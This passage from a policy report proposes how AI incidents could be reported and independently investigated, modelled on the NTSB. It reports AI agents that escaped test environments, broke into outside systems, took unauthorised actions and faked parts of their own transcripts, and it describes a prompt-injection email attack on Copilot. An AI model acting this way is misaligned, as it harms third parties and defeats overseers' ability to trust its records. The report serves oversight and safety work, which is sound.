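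Models from different developers can share the same flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) notes that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A lender that uses one company's model to check another's therefore gets less protection than it might expect, and so does a developer that uses one AI model to monitor another.

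## Independent investigation of incidents

A shared warning helps other companies only if it identifies the cause correctly. A competitor that acted on Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins, before Anthropic decided that its models had been reckless, might have checked its own network settings but not its models. In American transport, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the causes of accidents, including some involving automated cars.

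### How the NTSB works

On March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. As in the agent incidents of 2026, a company's test of an AI system harmed someone outside the company.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because a regulator's own decisions may help cause an accident. When the NTSB investigated the 2025 collision near Washington, the first cause it listed was the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path.

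NTSB investigators can take wreckage and recorders and subpoena documents and testimony. They also invite the companies involved to join as "parties", whose engineers help gather and interpret the facts under the Board's supervision. Parties can't send lawyers and don't write the analysis, but they may submit their own view of the cause.

In the Tempe case, the car's records showed that its software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at her phone. In November 2019 the Board named the operator's inattention as the "probable cause", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

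The Board's finding of probable cause does not determine legal liability. Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, and prosecutors dealt with the operator separately. Courts can still use the investigators' factual reports, so a company that cooperates is only partly protected.

The Board's investigations end with recommendations, which it cannot enforce. A full investigation usually takes one to two years, during which an AI developer may replace its leading model several times. The Board can issue urgent recommendations sooner, as it did within six weeks of the Washington collision.

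### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to AI agents. They distinguish three types of cause:

- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, or harness, that links the model to its tools.
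- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a misleading webpage.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly.

"Cognitive" here refers to observable behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them.

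Suppose a dentist falls ill and a receptionist tells the practice's AI agent to "clear Tuesday". The agent cancels all 204 Tuesday appointments for the next 17 weeks. An investigator has several explanations to test.

| Possible cause | Type | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The receptionist's exact words |
| The calendar tool reads "Tuesday" as every Tuesday | Contextual | The tool's version and instructions, and the command it received |
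| The scaffolding dropped part of the calendar's reply | System | Logs of what went into and out of the scaffolding |
| The agent received a warning and overlooked it | Cognitive | Everything the model received, and the reasoning it wrote down |
| Training had rewarded the model for finishing without asking questions | System | Training records, a log of recent changes, and access to the model for tests |

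The request was ambiguous, and the tool's instructions confirm that a weekday without a date means every week. But before deleting anything, the calendar had returned a list of all 204 bookings for approval. To save money, the scaffolding passed only the first ten lines to the model. All ten were for the coming Tuesday, so the list looked right and the agent approved it. Without the scaffolding's log, an investigator would probably have blamed the model.

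The investigator can check this explanation by repeating the task 100 times with the shortened list and 100 times with the full one. If the agent always approves the short list but stops to ask a question in 95 of the runs with the full list, the missing lines probably caused the incident. In that case, retraining the model would have been the wrong fix. Any business that uses the same scaffolding can learn from the case.

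Outsiders seldom have all the evidence they need to explain an incident. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the logs and the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, two errors that may need different fixes.

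Under one proposal, every incident report would include the exact model version, details of the tools and redacted logs. Companies would keep the full logs and training documents for investigators who asked for them. In severe cases, investigators could also work with the model itself, on the company's premises if necessary.

The model's written reasoning is useful evidence for all three types of cause, but it doesn't always accurately explain why the model acted. Experiments are a good way to check it. The Decoder describes METR proposals that would let investigators run the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which could be very expensive for a large model.

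The framework is weak on organisational causes. The aviation classification that Ezell and colleagues cite includes poor supervision and the influence of management, but their own three categories mostly describe the agent and its surroundings. An analyst could use them to explain why OpenAI's agents looked for a way to cheat, but they would help little in explaining why on-call staff let the run continue after an alert.

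### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Eight days after announcing the attack, OpenAI agreed terms for an outside inquiry. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out. No American law required OpenAI to allow the inquiry or, as Platformer points out, to publish so much detail. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

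OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which could shift some of the responsibility from the model to the test.

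OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | The full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The investigators found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They learned that agents had faked parts of some transcripts |

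To test whether they had enough evidence, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. An inquiry that ended after the planned two days would have missed the faked records.

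Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The Redwood investigator semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). A rival company's model might have caught some of the errors, but OpenAI would have had to let it read the transcripts.

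The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they couldn't repeat the attack under different conditions, whereas the investigator in the dentist's case did this with the cancelled appointments.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI let METR publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that it disclosed in the report any other removals that were important to its conclusions. Readers probably lost more information to the restrictions on scope than to the redactions. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern,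 whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and staff had performed.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covers the warnings since May, the staff's response and the planned repairs. METR did not see it beforehand and had agreed not to check its claims. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's report far more revealing and complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" in OpenAI's, especially about its decisions and safety culture. That is one commentator's opinion, but such a result was likely because OpenAI was investigating itself, while outsiders investigated the agents.

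### What legal powers would change

| | METR's inquiry | An AI investigator with the NTSB's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI | The investigating body |
| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI; questions agreed by both sides | Anything relevant, including managers' decisions |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply | Documents and testimony by subpoena, from suppliers and victims too |
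| Publication | OpenAI could redact | The investigating body decides, within legal limits |
| Time | Four weeks from agreement to publication | Usually one to two years, with urgent recommendations sooner |
| Repairs | Outside the scope | Public recommendations and replies |

The speed of METR's inquiry is an advantage, and so is the fact that it happened at all. But Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most at stake chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering for such inquiries.

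GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require them. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to answer questions in its enforcement inquiry, but unlike the NTSB, it can also fine them. Companies therefore have the same reason to be guarded as pilots had before NASA took over collecting their reports.

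### Independence and expertise

Few people outside the leading developers can interpret the transcripts of a thousand agents, and many who have the skill depend on developers for access. METR says it knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgements during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't need to worry about future invitations, but might not understand the evidence. Ezell and colleagues list regulators' lack of technical expertise among the main obstacles to using their framework.

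The NTSB addresses this problem through its party system. In March 2018 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The Board needed Tesla's help to decode the car's data. Less than three weeks after the crash, the Board removed Tesla as a party for publishing details that investigators had not yet verified, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The Board still completed its investigation. An agency investigating AI incidents could similarly direct OpenAI's engineers to find and explain the data, then write the analysis without them. It would need enough experts of its own to notice a misleading explanation.

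Government testers already have some of the necessary skills. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October, Anthropic's under the title *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute didn't need an invitation to investigate because it had seen the behaviour in its own test. But it was also partly investigating itself, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

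### How much to publish

A detailed report could help attackers copy a method or help competitors build a more capable model. Transport investigators face a similar problem with cockpit voice recordings, which can include pilots' last words. Congress has forbidden the NTSB to release the recordings but lets it publish transcripts of the relevant parts. METR's paraphrases of the models' reasoning were a similar compromise, but under a rule that OpenAI wrote itself.

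METR's other work shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the next month, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still tell readers about the removals and describe most of what was missing.

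Both assessed risks rather than incidents, but similar redactions in an incident report would prevent other developers from judging whether the stated cause was right. Those developers most need the lessons, but they are also the competitors from whom a company most wants to hide its methods. An independent body could withhold instructions for an attack while publishing facts that are merely embarrassing or commercially awkward.

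### Checking the repairs

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, then publishes the reply and its assessment of that reply, such as "open – acceptable response" or "closed – unacceptable action". The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, but private companies don't have to reply. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the Board asked six carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five responded, but in February 2020 the Board's chairman said that it had been waiting 881 days for Tesla's response. Publicity had not made Tesla respond, but it let prospective buyers, insurers and regulators see that the company hadn't.

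GovAI would go further by requiring AI developers to plan repairs and having somebody check that the developers carry them out. Suppose an investigator recommends that a developer's monitors stop any agent that reaches the internet without permission. The investigator shouldn't close the recommendation just because the developer reports installing new monitors. Instead, they could plant 50 unauthorized attempts to reach the internet in ordinary test runs, and keep the recommendation open if the monitors missed six. The investigator would have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

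## How a working system could be built

An investigator can check a repair only if somebody reported the failure. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several systems for collecting AI incident reports. They disagree about who should have to report, which events should count and who should receive the reports.

### The main designs and where they differ

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the problem into seven choices, drawn from nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, healthcare, workplace safety and cybersecurity. The table applies these choices to two systems described earlier.

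| Choice | Options | NASA's system for pilots | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, or holding companies to account | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders or officials, to any suitable body | Aviation workers, to a research agency | Mainly developers, to a state emergency office |
| Kind of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
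| How far the danger had gone | Hazard, exposure of the hazard to the outside world, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the state, left out of its yearly summary |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A yearly summary, and fines for breaking the law |

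The first choice largely determines the others. Few systems manage both learning and accountability, so a country that wants both may need more than one. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. But separate systems can also multiply without a plan. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

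CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on events the law doesn't cover, and "citizen" reports from the public and journalists. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, supports mandatory reporting with figures from healthcare and road safety. New York's mandatory scheme recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state in a similar period. Between 2016 and 2021, the US highway safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report crashes, it recorded 522 in under two years.

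Both comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of a legal duty. The voluntary hospital scheme covered a narrower category, deaths and severe harm, and the highway agency would not have investigated every crash it knew about. Some evidence also suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

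GovAI concentrates on the gaps that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
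6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Covering training and evaluation would have made the biggest difference in 2026, because most of the known agent incidents happened there.

Ortega's proposal would cover only threats to national security from released models, but would give the government much stronger powers. In a hypothetical example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to an electricity company's staff. Six hours later, the developer phones a government agency, which warns the company and passes the attacker's details to the police. After 20 days, with the danger contained, the agency examines the full logs and finds out how the attacker got past the model's filter. It then writes new tests that all developers must run before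 releasing a model.

Under this plan, one agency would both investigate incidents and order changes, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Splitting these jobs is safer for AI, as in aviation, where the NTSB investigates and the FAA orders changes. An agency that has ordered a safeguard may be reluctant to find that it failed.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and to label the collection clearly as security data. He expects the label to prevent disputes between security specialists and people who study other harms. The five break-ins of 2026 would belong in such a collection because each was a security incident for the victim. McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the main terms and start with voluntary reporting. A House bill introduced later that month would instead require developers of the most advanced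 models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

These proposals differ most over near misses. GovAI wants a legal duty to report them, while the Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. A compromise is possible because developers can be required to report an event without being punished for it, as in Denmark's aviation scheme. A reporting system for AI could begin with voluntary near-miss reports and make them compulsory for the largest developers once its staff could handle the volume.

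### Who should receive the reports

The host needs people's trust, legal powers and technical knowledge. It also needs to resist capture, which happens when an organisation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch.

| Host | Trust | Powers | Expertise | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Low among people who fear a fine | Can demand answers and impose fines | Often limited | Moderate |
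| Technical institute, such as NIST | Fairly high, because it can't fine anyone | None over developers | High | Moderate, because it needs developers' cooperation |
| Independent safety board, like the NTSB | High, if it stays out of enforcement | Can demand evidence but not order repairs | Would have to build it | Low, if its funding is secure |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | High among members, lower among outsiders | Only those that members grant | Highest | Highest |

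A regulator that hosts the reporting system may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. An industry body may choose a scope that suits its members. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers only national security and public safety (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so a chatbot that worsens one user's delusions would probably fall outside it.

Dividing the work among several bodies is better than looking for one ideal host. In the United States, NIST could receive and analyse reports, an independent board could investigate the worst incidents, and existing regulators could enforce the law. Developers could keep exchanging sensitive technical details through their own forum. But NIST's current guidance also directs reports to the National Security Agency, and a foreign company may not want to describe its weaknesses to an American intelligence agency.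 Congress could limit what NIST may pass on.

Congress may create the board first. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from November. The board would be far more useful if it could demand evidence and publish its findings without a developer's consent.

A trusted host isn't enough to make a reporting system work. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on its successful one for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Competing AI developers may be just as hard to recruit, and they lack the strong unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. So that reporters can see their reports are being used, the host should tell each of them what it did with the report, even if it only found no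 similar cases.

### Five stages

A government could build the system in the order below. The staff numbers are rough estimates for the United States.

| Stage | Extra staff | Legal authority needed | Possible without new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common form and contact point | 12 | A statute to make one form satisfy every reporting duty | Agencies agree on a form, and companies use it voluntarily |
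| 2. Near-miss reports with limited protection | 6 | A statute to keep reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests | Regulators promise leniency in their own enforcement |
| 3. Pooled analysis | 10 | Power to make agencies pass on reports, with privacy rules | Agencies, companies and public databases agree to share |
| 4. Investigation | 20 | Power to demand evidence, preserve it and publish findings | Developers sign terms with investigators in advance |
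| 5. Cross-border alerts | 5 | A treaty, if the duty is to be binding | National contact points sign a memorandum |

The total is 53 people, about one and a half times the size of the AI Office's enforcement unit in August 2026.

### A form and a telephone number

Someone who discovers a rogue AI agent at 3 a.m. shouldn't have to work out which agency is responsible. An AI contact point could take the report and pass it to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Staffing one telephone around the clock takes about five full-time employees, so two telephones would take about ten. Two more people could maintain the form.

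The first report should require only facts that a company can establish in an hour or two: when the event happened, when somebody recognised it, which model was involved, which outside systems it reached and whether it has stopped. The company can add the cause and the repairs later. Sidhu and colleagues have proposed a template, but they say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The contact point could avoid this problem by giving every event its own number and giving events that appear to have the same cause a second, shared number.

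Most victims will never report the problem to a government agency. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency, with some telling more than one. Companies that put AI into their products therefore have to pass complaints on. Having to explain how the model failed would burden small firms, so a ten-person company could fill in one page about what happened and keep its records, while the developer supplies the technical details.

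American agencies could start most of this now. More than 400 people attended NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, and NIST lists information sharing among the areas for future work. States with reporting laws could agree to accept the same form, but until a statute makes that form sufficient everywhere, a developer may still have to file separate reports about the same event.

### Near misses and legal exposure

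Lawyers may advise a company not to write down how close it came to causing harm. Legal protection could make people more willing to report. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were shielded from legal discovery, the process by which the other side in a lawsuit obtains documents. The survey measured only stated intentions, but Denmark's experience with aviation reports suggests the same effect.

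The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts. If an agent cancelled a freight company's bookings, the company could still sue the developer and obtain the logs, but it couldn't use the developer's confidential report as evidence. A developer that caused serious harm or hid the event would get no protection from fines. Regulators could try this approach in their own enforcement before any legislature acts, but they can't stop a private lawsuit.

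Developers could also protect themselves by keeping fewer records, as some companies do when they expect incident documents to be used in court. Any law that protects reports should therefore specify which logs a developer must keep.

Deposits could also give developers a financial incentive to report incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay money into a scheme before joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. If a developer deposited $50 million and recovered $10 million a year, hiding an incident would put more money at risk than California's maximum fine of $1 million. The deposit only deters concealment if somebody can detect it, so it would work best alongside random checks of the logs.

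The contact point also has to handle a large number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, the nine incidents or groups of incidents in the earlier table would correspond to about 2,700 near misses. Six people could handle these in a year if each near miss took half a day. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and it could be much higher. If it is, the contact point could accept periodic totals for the most trivial kinds of near miss, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

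### Pooling reports and investigating them

Hospital and bank regulators will always want some different information. CSET proposes a "federated" system, in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and other organisations adapt them. Each agency would keep its own detailed files but send a few standard fields to a shared collection, including the model's version, the type of failure and the dates. A team of ten engineers and statisticians could then look for patterns across industries.

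Other countries could start smaller. Shaffer Shane suggested a pilot database in Britain's technology department that would at first cover only the most urgent gap and might later collect reports from all British regulators.

A collection of AI failures would attract attackers and rival developers. The host could reduce the risk by storing instructions for reproducing attacks apart from the other records and giving fewer people access to them. Most warnings can leave those instructions out.

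Investigators do need such details, and they need the power to obtain them. A board that completed six investigations a year, each taking five people six months, would need 15 investigators. Another five people could handle legal work and protect the evidence.

Until a board has legal powers, developers can agree with investigators on the terms of an inquiry before an incident happens. OpenAI and METR settled the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry only after the attack. A standing agreement could give investigators access to all relevant transcripts, let them examine managers' decisions and limit what the developer may remove from the published report. Governments that buy AI services could require such an agreement in their contracts.

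### An international AI alert

An AI agent can cross a border in less than a second. A national contact point has no authority over companies abroad, but it can send a warning. It should send one when a failure has reached or could soon reach another country and somebody there could act on the information. The warning would give the time of the event, the model or product involved, the signs to look for, an immediate protective measure and a number to call.

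Sharing reports internationally comes last because a country can't pass on reports that it doesn't collect. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its own. Governments may also disagree about which failures are serious enough for an alert. The Future Society (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens treated a shared understanding of unacceptable AI risks as an urgent priority.

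A memorandum between a few governments would be enough to start. Dealing with a developer in a country that hasn't joined is harder. The EU can question American developers because they sell their models in Europe. That approach works less well for an open-weight model, whose developer has no logs of private use. The contact point could still warn the websites that host the model and the companies that have built products on it.

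A UN advisory group called for a global AI incident reporting system in 2023, but no international body had set one up by July 2025. A 2025 policy document from China's foreign ministry supports sharing information about AI threats and developing emergency response mechanisms worldwide, although it was unclear how this would work.

### An incident in the finished system

In an invented case, Alder, a Californian AI developer, is training an agent on a copy of a freight-booking website. A supplier called Rigg built the copy. Rigg's latest update has accidentally reset the network settings, so the agent can reach the internet. It finds a real freight company in Rotterdam and cancels 14 customers' bookings to make room for an imaginary shipment.

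| Hour | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent cancels the bookings; Alder's network gateway adds an agent identifier to each request | Nobody has noticed |
| 1 | The gateway software flags the unfamiliar address and pauses the run | Alder's duty engineer learns that an agent has left the test |
| 2 | A customer complains, and the freight company finds the identifier in its website log and calls the Dutch contact point | The Dutch contact point learns that Alder's agent was responsible |
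| 3 | Alder's engineer reads the transcript, then calls the freight company and the American contact point | The freight company learns which bookings to restore |
| 5 | An American analyst searches earlier reports and finds a near miss from another developer, Birch, that was using the same Rigg test | The American contact point learns that Rigg may be the common cause |
| 8 | Rigg finds the fault and identifies six customers with the update | The American contact point learns which developers are exposed |
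| 10 | The American contact point tells all six to disconnect the test and search their logs | Four more developers learn of the danger |
| 15 | One of them, Cedar, finds that its agent entered a Canadian university's server four days ago, and calls the university | The university learns of a break-in that it had missed |
| 18 | The American contact point sends an international alert | Contact points in other countries learn what to look for |
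| 24 | Alder and Cedar file their first mandatory reports; the safety board opens an investigation | The regulator learns of both incidents, and all the companies learn which records to keep |

On the third day Alder corrects its report, because the agent had cancelled 17 bookings. The companies publish the basic facts within a month. The board later finds that Rigg never checked its network settings after updates, and that none of its customers had required it to.

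Birch's report makes the biggest difference. Birch's firewall had blocked its agent nine days earlier and nobody was hurt, so most of today's laws would not have required a report. Without the report, the analyst would have known of only one incident at one developer and might have taken days to suspect Rigg. The Canadian university might never have heard about its break-in. In the real case, Irregular warned developers at least seven weeks after Gemini's break-ins.

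The system would have been much slower if the agent had bypassed the gateway. There would have been no alert or identifier, and the freight company would probably have blamed a website fault. Alder would have had to find the incident in a routine search of its transcripts. If somebody had been running an open-weight model at home, there might have been no transcripts to search. The Dutch contact point could only have kept the freight company's report and waited for similar ones.

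### How fast the system should be

The 2026 incidents suggest where targets would help most. The seven-day limit for detection comes from public health's 7-1-7 measure. The other limits below are proposals for AI agents in training and testing.

| Step | Target | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event to recognition | 7 days | 0 of 6 met it; the median was 70 to 94 days |
| Recognition to telling the victim | 24 hours | About 1 of 3, with the slowest taking up to 11 days |
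| Recognition to first report to the authorities | 24 hours | Too few published dates |
| Recognition to warning other exposed companies | 3 days | Too few published dates |
| Recognition to publishing basic facts | 30 days | 3 or 4 of 5; the median was 11 days |

Much of the delay came from not looking, so a seven-day limit is less ambitious than that record suggests. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to search, and a developer could run a similar search every week. Because Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts, developers would also need a complete list of where their logs are. A 30-day limit would be a reasonable first step, and only the Hugging Face attack would have met even that.

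The 24-hour limit for telling the authorities matches Ortega's proposal and is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. It is realistic only if the first report can be incomplete. Telling the victim shouldn't wait for that report, because stolen passwords may still work.

Targets and deadlines can discourage developers from searching their old files, because finding a year-old failure would worsen their average. The host should apply the seven-day limit only to events that occur after the rule takes effect, and report older discoveries separately. It should also keep updating the figures for past months, because the failures that take longest to detect are added last.

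Drills would test parts of the system that real incidents rarely reach. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in which CISA and companies simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system. Another exercise could begin with a developer's own agent attacking somebody else. Testers could plant traces of a harmless escape in the developer's training logs, have a pretend victim call the contact point at night, and measure how long anyone takes to connect the call to the logs.
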